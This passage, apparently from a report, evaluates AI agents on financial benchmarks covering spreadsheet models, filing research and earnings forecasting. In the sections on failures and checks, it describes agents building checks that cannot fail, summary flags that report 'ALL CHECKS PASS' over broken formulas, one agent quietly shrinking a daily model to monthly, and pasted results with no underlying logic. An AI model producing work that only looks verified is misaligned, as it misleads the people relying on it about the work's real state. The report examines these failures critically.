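| LBO (leveraged buyout, a purchase made largely with borrowed money) | 70 | 69 | 62 |

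Vals AI attributes the low scores on DCF and LBO models to their long chains of linked calculations. An early error affects most of the workbook, while an error in a data-room summary usually stays in one table. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because merger models also link many calculations to combine two companies' accounts, and all three agents scored above 80 on them. With about seven tasks of each type, one or two unusually hard ones could also account for part of the gap.

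### Right formulas, wrong numbers

In scratch mode, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 89% of formula checks, 81% of presentation checks and only 64% of number checks. A formula passes if it uses the right cells, even if one of those cells contains a wrong value. In the DCF example at the start of this section, a single wrong input would make the agent fail all three number checks, but it would still pass all three formula checks.

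These results also suggest that the errors are not independent. If a number depended on 30 formulas, each with an independent 89% chance of being right, it would be right only 3% of the time. Claude Fable 5.1 did much better than that, so either its errors cluster in a few places or many of the checked numbers come early in the calculation and depend on fewer formulas. If the errors do cluster, correcting a few inputs could fix a large part of the workbook.

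Other tests of deal work found similar weaknesses. *DeepFinance* (Hahn et al., 2026) gave agents 21 tasks, each with about 19 files, that take a professional 27.1 hours on average. The agents had to choose between conflicting sources and make their own assumptions. GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 57.6% of the grading criteria. The leading models often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs. They also found evidence that mattered for the decision but did not act on it.

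Handshake AI, a company that evaluates AI models, tested agents on junior banking work that takes people 15 to 30 hours. In some tasks, the company corrected an input late, so the agent had to carry the change through work it had already done. According to a news report, 商傳媒's *頂尖 AI 實測投行初階工作 合格率僅一成難以替代人力* (2026), the three best models earned about 70% of the available points on average, but the best, Claude Opus 5, fully passed only about 11% of the tasks. Most of the mistakes were small, such as citing the wrong figure or forgetting to attach a file. An agent loses few points for such mistakes but can fail a whole task because of them, as in the test by Poeltl and colleagues.

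### How to stop an error from spreading

A reconciliation total checks a calculated figure against another that it must match. For example, assets must equal liabilities plus shareholders' equity, and regional sales must add up to the total in the company's filing. In a sample task from Vals AI, the agent has to build such checks itself to confirm that revenue and customer numbers agree between sheets. These checks catch missing or duplicated rows, as in the sales file, but not the wrong growth rate in the DCF example, because the workbook adds up at either 3% or 4%.

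Checking intermediate steps saves more work than checking only the final answer. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right in a 100-step calculation. If a perfect check at the end shows only whether the answer is right, the agent would have to start over after each failure and would need 2.7 attempts on average. With a perfect check after every 25 steps, it would repeat only the block that failed and do about 29% more work than in a single error-free run. Real checks miss some errors, so they would save less work than this.

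Recalculating a result independently can also catch errors, but running the same model a second time is only partly independent. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of sets of repeated attempts had either all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Sinha and colleagues found that taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly, and that asking models to verify their own answers did not fully stop mistakes from causing more mistakes.

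Using a different method is a better check than rerunning the same formulas. An analyst could value the company using the price-to-profit ratios of similar companies. If that gives about $4 a share, a DCF result of $6.50 needs an explanation. A second model that collects the inputs from the original filings, without access to the first workbook, could also find a copying mistake that a rerun would repeat.

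Errors have fewer chances to spread when a calculation has fewer steps. A direct connection to a data provider removes the step of copying figures from a document, and a tested template removes many decisions about formulas. The best agents on Vals AI's benchmark scored 8 to 11 points higher with a template than without one, although the two modes are graded differently, so the template may not account for the whole difference. Starting each part of the work in a new chat that contains only checked results may also help. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, removing earlier answers from the prompt made models without reasoning less likely to repeat their mistakes.

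If a reviewer has time to check only part of a workbook, the inputs are usually the best place to start. The DCF example has five, and the reviewer can compare the cash forecast, debt and number of shares with their sources in a few minutes. The discount and growth rates take longer, because the reviewer has to judge whether they are reasonable as well as check that the agent copied them correctly.

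## Building a complete financial model from nothing

A reviewer can check a financial model's inputs in a few minutes only if the builder put them in one place and made every formula refer to them. An agent that starts with only instructions and a list of assumptions has to design that layout itself. Agents often get the numbers right but still produce a workbook that colleagues can't safely use.

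### What colleagues do with a workbook

Managers and clients try out their own assumptions in a model, and other colleagues have to work with it too. A second analyst may trace the value of a share back through the formulas. Six months later, somebody may add new accounts or move the start date because a deal was delayed.

Unclear workbooks can be expensive. When Barclays bought assets of the failed bank Lehman Brothers in 2008, it took on 179 more than it meant to because of a confusing spreadsheet, according to Poeltl and colleagues.

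Finance professionals largely agree on what makes a model safe to pass on. These are the main qualities, applied to the shop chain:

| Quality | Bad version | Good version |
|---|---|---|
| Separate inputs | Three sheets each contain their own 3% growth rate | One inputs sheet contains it, and every formula refers to that cell |
| No hard-coded values | `=B4*1.03` | `=B4*(1+Growth)`, where "Growth" is the name of the input cell |
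| One date drives the timeline | Somebody typed 2027, 2028 and 2029 above the columns | The first column takes its date from one cell, and each later column adds a year |
| Readable formulas | One cell calculates profit, tax and discounted cash together | Each has its own labelled row |
| Working checks | A cell always shows "OK" | A cell turns red when assets don't equal liabilities plus equity |

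The error in the second row is the most dangerous. When a manager changes growth to 2%, part of the model updates, but the formula containing 1.03 still uses 3%, and no error message appears.

### A test of 101 models

Poeltl and colleagues turned these qualities into 129 criteria for their test, MBABench-2.0. Its 101 tasks cover 16 kinds of financial model, including company valuations, debt schedules, budgets and retirement plans. Finance experts wrote all the tasks from scratch, so the solutions were not already on the internet for a language model to learn. Half the tasks are rated Medium-Hard or Hard. The longest would take a modeller with at least three years of experience an estimated 33 hours.

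Each agent gets a workbook with instructions, assumptions and blank answer cells, plus a short document of house rules. For example, costs must be negative, typed inputs must be blue, and the cover must have a single warning flag for all checks. The researchers spent more than $57,000 collecting about 2,000 attempts by agents built on 8 models.

GPT-6 Astra in Codex had the highest pass rate, 16%, and many of the weaker agents passed no tasks. Numerical accuracy was much higher. The most accurate agent got every answer right on 59% of tasks rated Medium or harder and on 45% of the 20 Hard tasks. The top agents got most of the Easy tasks right. Since no agent passed more than 16% of the tasks, at least 43% of the most accurate agent's workbooks must have had the right numbers but failed for other reasons.

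Fixed rules grade 20 of the criteria, including whether the numbers are right. GPT-5.6 Sol grades the other 109, so the results depend on its accuracy. The researchers first tested it on one criterion at a time. For each of the 109, they made a workbook that met the criterion and a copy with one deliberate violation, then had the model grade all 218 files three times. It got 98.2% of the verdicts right, missed 3.4% of the violations and raised one false alarm in 327 gradings of the workbooks that met their criterion.

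It did worse on agents' real workbooks, where it missed 11.1% of the violations. It also wrongly flagged 1.8% of the criteria that were met. At that rate, even a perfect workbook would get about two false alarms, which is one reason the pass rule includes a tolerance. The researchers calculate that a perfect workbook would pass 94.6% of the time.

They also regraded 303 attempts with Claude Fable 5.1 as the judge. Its scores were 1.9 points out of 100 lower on average, but it ranked the three agents in the same order and didn't favour its own work. When GPT-5.6 Sol graded the same workbooks repeatedly, two gradings of a workbook disagreed on whether it passed only 1.5% of the time. Most workbooks fail, and it is easy to agree on those, so the low rate is limited evidence that the grading is consistent.

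### Why the numbers come out wrong

The researchers went through every attempt with a wrong final number and gave each a main cause.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Paid staff a full month's salary twice a month |
| Lack of professional judgment | 28% | Repaid debt only from cash and left an agreed credit line unused |
| Delivery or technical failure | 15% | Built the model but left every answer cell blank |
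| Implementation error | 11% | Modelled 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
| Missing sense check | 2% | Let the share of customers using a product grow past 100%, which made the market about 50 times too large |

The last figure probably understates how useful sense checks are. The doubled salaries are counted here as a misreading, but a comparison with last year's payroll would also have caught them.

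The causes of failure varied with the strength of the agent. Among the 12 stronger agents, built on Claude and GPT models, misreading and poor judgment caused 85% of the failures, and errors in building or delivering the financial model caused 13%. Among the eight weaker agents, built on Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen models, the figures were 52% and 47%. The stronger agents made far fewer building errors, but not fewer misreadings or errors of judgment.

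A likely reason is that building errors show up in the workbook. A broken formula shows #NAME?, and a balance sheet with a missing item doesn't balance, so an agent that recalculates its workbook can find the problem and fix it. But if an agent misreads the instructions and builds a model in which everyone is paid twice, the model still balances, and the agent can find the mistake only by going back to the instructions. Part of the contrast may also come from how failures are counted. If a weak agent leaves all its answers blank, that counts as a delivery failure, and nobody learns whether it also misread the task.

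Firms could reduce the errors of judgment by writing down for the agent the unwritten rules that a new employee picks up in the first month, such as "draw on the credit line before missing a repayment." Misreadings are harder to prevent this way, since the agent already had the correct instruction in writing.

### 3,653 linked days

In DayMonthYear, one of the Medium-Hard tasks, simple steps add up to a difficult model. The agent has to forecast a company's income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement for each of the 3,653 days from the start of 2027 to the end of 2036. It then values the company with a monthly DCF and answers 130 questions. An experienced modeller would need about nine hours.

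Each day's closing cash is the next day's opening cash. If the agent fails to deduct one $100 expense from cash, every later day's cash balance is $100 too high.

Calendar calculations cause more errors. Some costs average $100 per calendar day, but the company pays them only on weekdays. A week should cost $700, so the model has to assign $140 to each weekday. An agent that assigns $100 instead gets a weekly total of only $500. Monthly totals depend on the number of weekdays. January 2027 has 21, which makes $2,940, and March has 23, which makes $3,220. Spreading the yearly total evenly over 12 months therefore gives the wrong figure for nearly every month.

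It is also easy to get the valuation date wrong. The instructions require the company's value on 20 July 2027, but Excel's NPV function, the obvious tool, here gives the value on 31 December 2026. At a discount rate of 8%, the 201-day difference changes the value by about 4%. The error is easy to miss because the uncorrected result looks reasonable.

The hardest part to set up is a circular calculation. The discount rate is an average of the returns that shareholders and lenders demand, weighted by how much of the company each group finances. But the value of the shareholders' part comes from the valuation, which is itself calculated using the discount rate.

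The shop chain shows how to solve this. It has $600m of debt, expects $50m of cash next year and grows at 3%. Suppose shareholders demand 9.5% and lenders 7%, and ignore tax. Start with a guess that the shares are worth $600m in total, calculate the discount rate and the value, and feed the result back in:

| Round | Shares assumed to be worth | Discount rate | Value of the business | Shares after deducting debt |
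|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600m | 8.25% | $952m | $352m |
| 2 | $352m | 7.93% | $1,015m | $415m |
| 3 | $415m | 8.02% | $996m | $396m |
| 4 | $396m | 7.99% | $1,001m | $401m |

The figures settle at a discount rate of 8% and an equity value of $400m, or $4.00 per share, as in the earlier DCF example. An agent that stops after the first round reports $3.52 per share, using a discount rate that doesn't match its own valuation.

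Only one agent answered all 130 questions correctly. Seven made the same mistake on a question about share capital, giving the balance ($933.6m) instead of the cash movement ($26.4m). GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT for Excel made errors in the daily balance sheet that put its cash off by about $47m, and it also got the circular calculation wrong. Kimi K3, in the researchers' own harness, made the task smaller by modelling 120 months instead of 3,653 days.

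The agent with the 130 right answers was Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Cowork, and its workbook failed too. The agent had hardcoded the dates and the ten-year horizon, so a colleague who wanted to start a year later or forecast 12 years would have to edit the model by hand. The workbook also broke when important inputs changed a lot. Each flaw violated one of the most important criteria, and a workbook can violate only one of those and still pass.

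This matters even though the instructions specified ten years, because the house rules told agents to build models that people can extend, and analysts routinely rerun models with new dates. Eleven of the 14 agents that ran in commercial apps, coding environments or Excel add-ins had the same problem on this task.

### Checks that always pass

Nearly every agent adds a sheet of checks, with a flag on the cover that summarises them, but many of the checks can't fail. On one task, GPT-6 Astra forecast each figure as the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest values from those years, which is true of any average.

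The summary flag can also be wrong. Grok 4.6 used this formula:

```
=IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30,"FAIL")=0,"OK","FAIL")
```

The formula behind the summary flag counts the cells that contain "FAIL", so if a check breaks and shows #VALUE!, the flag stays on "OK". Dozens of workbooks had this fault. It would be safer to count the passes and show "OK" only if all 24 cells passed. In one workbook by Claude Opus 5, the summary read "ALL CHECKS PASS" while the debt calculation contained #NAME? errors.

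Even a working check usually compares the financial model only with itself, so it can't catch a misreading. Claude Fable 5.1 did better than the others because, in Claude Code and Claude Cowork, it often compared its main results with outside figures such as typical profit margins. However, it sometimes derived the "outside" range from its own inputs. Reviewers should therefore see what a check compares before relying on a passing result.

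Long formulas make such faults harder to find. Claude Fable 5.1 answered one of the Hard tasks correctly, but it used nested formulas across roughly 150,000 cells, and few managers would have time to trace them.

### Why nearly right workbooks fail

An earlier test shows how large the gap between partial credit and a pass can be even when nobody grades style. For most tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), financial experts built complete workbooks and then removed parts or planted errors. The agent has to restore them, so it doesn't have to design the layout. The test has 321 tasks, and its workbooks average about 12 sheets. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of eight models from early 2026, with 34.89% of the tasks. Its results on the three cell-based types were:

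| Type of task | Required cells right | Tasks with every cell right |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a small template | 92.0% | 52.6% |
| Complete a financial model | 89.7% | 34.0% |
| Find and fix errors | 50.4% | 12.0% |

When calculating the debt-to-equity ratio in a model of Procter & Gamble, the agent copied part of a neighbouring formula that also counted short-term loans, and one of its results was 0.46 instead of 0.23. It filled in 88% of the cells correctly but failed the task. In a bank's model, its formulas matched the textbook but referred to the wrong rows, and only 3 of 73 cells were correct.

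Finding errors was hardest, partly because the agent isn't told where they are. In one buyout model, the agent found all three places where a figure was counted twice but repaired only two. In another workbook, it was supposed to correct font colours but instead changed a value from –0.3 to 0.3.

With style criteria included, the pass rate is even more sensitive to small differences in how often an agent meets each criterion. Suppose all 129 criteria of MBABench-2.0 applied to a workbook, the agent got every number right, and it had the same independent chance of meeting each remaining criterion. Under the pass rule, it would pass 90% of the time if that chance were 98%, 39% if it were 95%, and 2% if it were 90%. Real violations aren't independent, but this sensitivity explains how an agent can average about 90 points out of 100 and still rarely pass.

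Lau and colleagues found a similar gap for GPT-5.4 in BankerToolBench, their test of investment-banking work. The tasks average about 150 criteria each, and they warn that even a score above 95 doesn't make a document fit for a client. In one merger model, GPT-5.4 added $75m of cost savings to revenue instead of subtracting it from costs. The error doesn't change profit, but it overstates the combined company's revenue by $75m. Claude Opus 4.6 produced workbooks that looked good at first glance, but most of the key values in its financial models were hard-coded.

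In the first MBABench, Yen and colleagues reported only partial-credit scores. The best agents' scores fell from 92.4 on Easy tasks to 72.6 on Medium-Hard ones. In a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows, Claude calculated everything outside Excel and pasted in the results. The values were correct but the workbook had no logic in it, so a grader who compared only the values would have given it full marks.

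### The same model in different harnesses

GPT-6 Astra passed far more of the 101 tasks in Codex than in ChatGPT. Accuracy changed much less between commercial harnesses, so the harness mostly affected how well agents finished the workbook.

The product a model ran in also made some small practical differences. GPT-6 Astra set up input cells to reject impossible entries in Codex, but in ChatGPT it switched the warnings off, so the cells would accept a growth rate of 300%. In Claude for Excel, Claude Fable 5.1 explained fewer of its formulas and used font colours less reliably, but it also built simpler financial models. On one task it let Excel repeat the circular calculation, whereas in Claude Code and Claude Cowork it wrote out the rounds of the calculation in 30 or more rows.

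Lau and colleagues found a much smaller effect. When they ran two models in three open-source harnesses, the average score varied by 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.2 points for GPT-5.2. The two findings are compatible because Lau and colleagues compared partial-credit scores. A few more or fewer violations in a workbook barely change those scores but can change the pass rate a lot. Zhu and colleagues found both patterns when they ran the Chinese model GLM-5 in four harnesses on 50 tasks. The share of correct cells varied by no more than about four points, but the share of tasks completed ranged from 8.7% to 15.5%.

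A poor harness can lower partial-credit scores too. Yen and colleagues found that the same models scored much lower in the team's own simple harness than in the vendors' products. To limit costs, the researchers' own harness in MBABench-2.0 stops after 40 model calls, which may be too few for a nine-hour task. Results from such harnesses probably understate what an analyst would get from a commercial product.

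The choice of product therefore matters most to a firm that wants to use workbooks with little editing. The commercial products differ little for an analyst who only needs the numbers and will rebuild the layout anyway.

### Objections to the 16%

The most obvious gap is that no people took the test. Poeltl and colleagues argue that a human pass rate would depend on how experienced the people were, how long they had and whether anyone reviewed their work, so no single figure would be the right comparison. They add that a workbook exists that meets each criterion the judge grades, and that agents pass some tasks. This shows that the standard can be met, but not that many analysts meet it. Even the reference solutions might not pass, because the researchers wrote them to get the answers right and sometimes left out documentation and formatting.

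The pass rule also tolerates only two violations among the least important criteria, so a workbook with every number right fails if it shows zeros as "0" instead of a dash, has too many borders and opens with the cursor in the wrong cell. Most managers would accept that workbook. The researchers don't report how many workbooks failed only for reasons like these, so the 16% may be well below the share that a firm could use. The accuracy figures don't depend on such details, and the best agent had at least one wrong answer in 41% of the tasks rated Medium or harder.

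Even there, a task fails if one answer out of as many as 130 is wrong, and unclear wording may have contributed to some misreadings. Seven agents gave the same wrong answer about share capital, so that question may have been easy to misunderstand. The researchers revised their instructions several times to remove ambiguities, but an analyst at work could have asked what a question meant.

Each agent also had only one attempt per task. With 101 tasks, chance alone could move a 16% pass rate by about seven points in either direction, and the 45% pass rate on Hard tasks comes from 9 successes out of 20. Lau and colleagues ran every task three times, and for most models the best of three attempts passed clearly more often than a single attempt, but the extra attempts help only if someone can tell which of the three workbooks is best.

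Other features of the test also make it easier than real work. The agents received every assumption in a labelled table, while an analyst first has to find the figures and decide which to believe. The test also omits models of mergers and leveraged buyouts, whereas more than 60% of BankerToolBench's tasks come from work on mergers and acquisitions.

All four tests grade only the first version an agent submits, so they don't measure how much the agent could improve it after feedback. In an office, a manager would send the workbook back with a note such as "let me change the start date", and the agent might fix it in a few minutes.

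## Researching companies and forecasting earnings

Before building a financial model, an analyst has to find the figures in a company's filings, adjust them so that companies are comparable, and decide what profit to expect. For clients to gain, the forecast must also differ from what other investors expect. If everybody already expects the shop chain's profit to rise by 10%, the share price reflects that, and correctly predicting the rise gives nobody a reason to trade.

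The best agents now answer most factual questions about filings correctly. The evidence on forecasting is weaker, mainly because a language model's training data may already include the outcome it is asked to forecast.

### Questions about company filings

The Finance Agent benchmark from Vals AI tests the research part of the job. Version 2 has 927 questions, set at the level of a second- or third-year investment-bank analyst, and the published scores come from 450 that Vals AI keeps private. The agent has six tools: a search of the US regulator's filings, a web search, a page downloader, a tool that answers questions about the downloaded pages, a calculator, and past share prices. It has two hours to answer each question.

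One sample question is whether the health insurer Centene had to pay its customers a rebate in 2020 or 2025, and in which year it came closer. US insurers owe rebates when they spend too little of their premiums on medical care. The minimum is 80% or 85%, depending on the type of plan. The agent has to find that rule, open two annual reports and divide the right figures:

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
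| Medical costs | $86,264m | $157,702m |
| Premiums | $100,055m | $171,556m |
| Medical costs as a share of premiums | 86.2% | 91.9% |
| Medical costs as a share of premiums and service revenue | 83.1% | 90.3% |

The arithmetic is simple, and the hard part is knowing which revenue to count. The third row uses the correct measure, which puts Centene above both minimums in both years and closer to owing a rebate in 2020. An agent that included service revenue would put Centene below 85% in 2020 and could conclude that it owed a rebate.

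Even this question is not entirely clear-cut, because the law applies the minimum to individual plans, and Centene had set aside $238m for rebates on some of them at the end of 2020 and $294m at the end of 2025. The sample answer, which got full marks, was "no" for the company as a whole, with a note mentioning these amounts.

Graders check several points in each answer. Some are dealbreakers, and an answer that fails one of those scores zero however good the rest is. Otherwise it earns partial credit. Three language models do the grading, and each agent takes the test three times. Gemini 4 Argon led version 2 in October 2026 with 65.40%, but scores varied widely by type of question:

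| Type of question | Example | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings analysis | How did Rapid7's quarter compare with its own guidance? | 84.8% |
| General, in words | How do Walmart, Costco and Target prioritise their spending? | 83.4% |
| General, in numbers | How many more days of stock does one DIY chain hold than another? | 81.8% |
| Market analysis | How did a company's shares react to the sale of its marinas? | 79.7% |
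| Disclosure analysis | How did Boeing's reporting by division change over three years? | 74.5% |
| Adjustments | How does Honeywell's official operating income relate to its own profit measure? | 60.5% |
| Comparables | Which large US banks hold the most capital above their required minimum? | 52.0% |
| Precedents | What did buyers pay for industrial distributors, relative to profit? | 49.8% |
| Financial modelling | Could Ralph Lauren justify buying its rival Capri? | 34.5% |

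The agent scores lowest when it has to apply the same accounting choice to many documents. Suppose the shop chain closes ten shops and reports a loss under official accounting rules, but a profit after adding back the closing costs. To compare it with five rivals, the agent has to find similar costs in each rival's footnotes and treat them the same way. If one of those figures is a dealbreaker and the agent gets it wrong, the whole answer scores zero.

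The 34.5% for modelling is well below the scores of over 70% on Vals AI's test of Excel models, but in that test the agent receives its data with the task. In this one, it must first extract the data from filings, and it has a calculator instead of a spreadsheet or a programming language. On one DCF question, Claude Opus 4.7 finished in 12 turns by sending calculations in batches. The small model GPT 5.4 Nano took 34 turns, mostly doing one calculation at a time, and its results were close but fell outside the permitted margin. An agent that could run code might well do better on these questions.

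Fewer answers are completely correct than a reader might expect from the partial-credit scores. Vals AI gives two figures for the highest share of answers that passed every check, 50.88% and 55.79%, so even the best agent left something out or got something wrong in almost half its answers.

### Newer models and a revised test

Comparing scores over time is difficult because Vals AI keeps changing the test. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 48.3% on the first version, from 2025, at an average cost of $3.69 per answer. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 64.37% on Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026), which included easy questions such as Salesforce's revenue in a single quarter. The same model scored 51.51% on version 2, which dropped most of the simple lookups and tightened the rules on rounding. Comparing the leading scores therefore understates how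 much agents improved during 2026.

Version 2.1 has revised questions and new judges. These are some of the scores from Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) as of 25 November, next to the scores on version 2:

| Model | Version 2 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | not tested | 69.5% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | not tested | 68.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.6% | 67.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.4% | 67.7% |
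| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58.1% | 67.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | not tested | 60.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.5% | 60.4% |

When Vals AI revised the questions and replaced the judges, Claude Opus 5.5 gained nine points and Gemini 4 Argon gained two, although neither model had changed. This erased a seven-point lead for Google's model, so the present one-point gap between Anthropic and Google means very little. OpenAI's models are further behind, and GPT-6.2 Astra barely narrowed the gap. It scored only 0.3 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on research, compared with 3.3 points higher on Excel models.

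An analyst's main product is a full report that makes an argument, which short questions can't test. AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026) cites Deep FinResearch Bench, in which reports by professional analysts scored 2.84 on a four-point quality scale and AI reports scored 2.31. AllMind is a vendor in this market and was summarising other people's work. Ratings of a report's quality also don't show whether its forecasts came true.

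### Machines against analysts

Research on machine forecasts began before ChatGPT. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) built a program to predict year-end share prices and compared its predictions with human analysts' target prices. The program combined several statistical learning methods and was not a language model. It used company accounts, industry and economic data, and the text of filings, but no analysts' forecasts. The full data set has 685,888 price forecasts by 10,287 analysts.

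For each forecast, the program learned only from data from the previous five years. Its forecasts were closer to the actual price than 53.7% of the analysts' forecasts from 2001 to 2016. When Cao and colleagues added the analysts' forecasts to its data, the combined version beat 57.3% of them and did better than the program alone in every year.

In the published version of the study, which covers the years through 2018, the program beat analysts in 54.5% of comparisons. Analysts' known biases explain little of that lead. Correcting for them raised the analysts' win rate from 45.5% to 46.5%, according to figures in Maryland Smith Research's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024). Combining analysts with the program helped most with extreme errors, avoiding about 90% of the analysts' and 40% of the program's.

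Cao and colleagues write that they kept improving the program until they were confident it could beat analysts as a group. If they judged this on the same years they report, part of its small lead may come from tuning the program to those years. They had the program forecast prices rather than earnings because managers have some control over reported earnings and may use that control to meet analysts' forecasts.

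In *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024) tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could predict if a company's earnings would rise or fall the next year. They gave it the company's balance sheet and income statement, without the company's name, dates or accompanying text, and told it to analyse the figures step by step. The test covered about 150,000 such cases spanning more than 50 years.

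| Forecaster | Correct direction |
|---|---|
| Neural network trained for this task | 60.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60.3% |
| Analysts | about 53% |
| Simpler statistical model | 52.9% |

GPT-4 Turbo predicted the direction of earnings more accurately than analysts, who could use any information they liked, and as accurately as a program built for the task. Its predictions were most useful when analysts disagreed or their forecasts were likely to be biased. But an investor can't trade on direction alone, because a correct prediction that earnings will rise is worth nothing if the market already expects it. The study's accuracy figures don't show how often GPT-4 Turbo was right when the market was wrong.

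The paper's status is also uncertain. Nikolaev withdrew its latest version from a public preprint server in February 2025. The publisher of a policy brief by Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev took the brief down at the author's request, pending revision. The numbers here come from the paper's November 2024 version.

### Look-ahead bias

Look-ahead bias is an inflated test result that arises because the forecaster already had information from after the forecast date. With a language model, it can happen like this:

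1. A company trains the model on text written up to June 2025. This includes news reports that the shop chain's profit rose in 2022.
2. In 2026, a researcher gives the model the chain's accounts for 2021 and asks it to predict the profit for 2022.
3. The model answers "up", and the researcher marks the forecast as correct.
4. An investor then uses the model to predict the profit for 2027. The training text contains nothing about 2027, so the model has to rely on analysis alone.

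The answer in step 3 looks the same whether it came from analysis or from memory. Suppose a model remembers the outcome for 20% of companies and is right 52% of the time about the rest. Its accuracy on past data would be 20% + 80% × 52%, or about 62%. That is higher than GPT-4 Turbo's result, but it would drop to 52% on new data, where the model has no outcomes to remember.

A forecasting test is worthless if the model remembers the results it is asked to predict. Memory is not a problem for questions about past filings, because a model that remembers Centene's 2020 premiums gives the same correct answer as one that looks them up.

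Lopez-Lira and colleagues showed in 2025 that language models can recall market and economic figures, often exactly, from the period their training data cover. Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date did not reliably prevent this. Training data can also bias a forecast without the model recalling a specific number. If the data show that a company became successful, or that 2008 was a bad year for banks, the model may lean towards the right answer.

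Agents that can search the web may also learn the outcome from an article written after the forecast date. This can invalidate a test even when the events happened after the model was trained.

Researchers can hide a company's identity, as Kim and colleagues did. To check that this worked, they asked GPT-4 Turbo to guess the company and year from the anonymous accounts. It named the right company in 0.07% of cases and the right year in 2.95%. Nearly all its guesses were 2019, 2020 or 2021, whatever the true year. Its earnings forecasts were also much less accurate in 1974, 2008–09 and 2020, when economic shocks hit companies. A model that recognised the year should have done better then. These results are good evidence that memory did not produce the 60% accuracy, at least for bare tables of numbers.

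Text is harder to disguise, because an earnings call (a conference call in which managers discuss results with analysts) is full of clues about the company. Removing the clues may also remove useful information. *Anonymization and Information Loss* compares scores that a language model gave to original and anonymised calls. In *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025), the scores from the original text were more strongly related to what happened later in all four tests:

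| Later outcome | Coefficient, original text | Coefficient, anonymised text |
|---|---|---|
| Swings in the share price | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| Investment spending | 0.043 | 0.033 |
| Sales growth | 1.803 | 1.550 |
| Growth in value added | 2.460 | 1.787 |

(A coefficient measures how strongly the outcome moves with the score, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable.)

One explanation is that the company's name gives the model context for a manager's remarks. Another is that the name cues information from the training data about what happened next. These are very hard to tell apart on past data, so anonymisation may remove too much or too little. Testing the model on events from after its training avoids the problem.

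### Results on fresh data

Kim and colleagues ran one such test. They used a version of GPT-4 Turbo whose training data ended in April 2023 to predict the 2023 financial year's earnings, which companies reported in early 2024. The model was right 58.96% of the time, compared with 59.10% for the neural network, so the result held up well. But accuracy in a single year depends heavily on the economy. It was 59.01% for 2019 and only 54.36% for 2021, so one year of fresh data is a small sample, even with thousands of companies in it.

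Koijen and Levy (2026), in *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, designed a benchmark that runs in real time, so no model can have seen the outcomes. AI systems read earnings announcements and call transcripts as they appear and try to explain how the share price moves at that moment. The best AI systems explain close to 20% of the variation in these moves, compared with 8% for standard methods.

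This is strong evidence that agents have become better at judging what an announcement means for a company's value, but not that they can predict the announcement. The systems use the text that moves the price, so a trader using them would have to act before the price finished moving. The systems also leave about 80% of the variation unexplained.

Cao and colleagues' results don't depend on a language model's memory either, since their program learned only from earlier years. The evidence that doesn't rely on remembered outcomes therefore supports three modest claims: machines can forecast prices slightly better than the typical analyst, GPT-4 Turbo could predict the direction of earnings about as well as a specialised program, and recent agents read announcements better than older methods. None of these studies compares analysts with a model from late 2026.

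### Backtests of AI portfolios

Cao and colleagues ran a backtest, a simulation of how much money a strategy would have made in the past. The strategy was to buy shares when their program's price forecast was above the typical analyst's and bet against shares when it was below. It would have earned 0.84% to 0.92% a month more than the portfolio's risks would explain, or around 11% a year. Kim and colleagues also report better returns for the risk taken when they traded on GPT-4 Turbo's predictions than when they used other models.

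Such figures attract investors, but they are easily inflated when a model remembers the outcomes from its training data. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026), which studies trading agents around earnings announcements and bad news, raises this objection in its title. It also cites papers called *Profit Mirage* and *The Alpha Illusion*, so researchers in the field now consider the problem standard.

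In JPMorgan's July 2026 backtest of AI portfolios, also, only results from the months after the models' training data ended can count as evidence of skill. For a model trained on text up to the end of 2025, that would leave about six months.

Six months is far too short. Suppose a strategy really beats the market by 1% a month, and luck typically moves its monthly result by 4% in either direction. The gains add up month by month, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of the number of months:

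| Length of test | Gain from skill | Typical effect of luck |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6% | 10% |
| 16 months | 16% | 16% |
| 64 months | 64% | 32% |

The gain takes more than five years to reach twice the typical effect of luck, a common minimum for statistical evidence. By then, the fund would have replaced its models several times. A firm can collect evidence much faster by testing individual forecasts, because thousands of companies report earnings every quarter.

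### When every firm has the same insight

Even if future tests show that agents forecast very well, the firms using them may not make more money, because securities analysis is competitive.

Suppose the shop chain's shares trade at $4.00, and a footnote in its new filing shows that they are worth $4.40. If only one fund notices the footnote, it can buy at about $4.00 and earn up to 10%. If fifty funds have agents that read every filing within minutes, they all try to buy at once, and the price quickly reaches $4.40. Most of the funds earn almost nothing, even though all fifty agents did the analysis correctly and without human help. A fund without an agent would do worse, since it might sell its shares for $4.00. Firms could therefore automate this work completely, and pay for it every year, without gaining an advantage over each other.

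The argument holds only if many firms can afford the analysis and their models reach similar conclusions. The first condition is already close to true for research questions. On version 2 of the Finance Agent test, the Chinese model GLM 5.3 Flash scored 57.85% at $0.10 per question, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.88% at $8.35.

There is also some evidence that different models make similar predictions. Kim and colleagues gave about 30,000 of their cases to both GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the two models made opposite predictions in only 6% of them. But both models received identical tables and instructions. Real firms use different data and prompts, so their agents probably agree less often.

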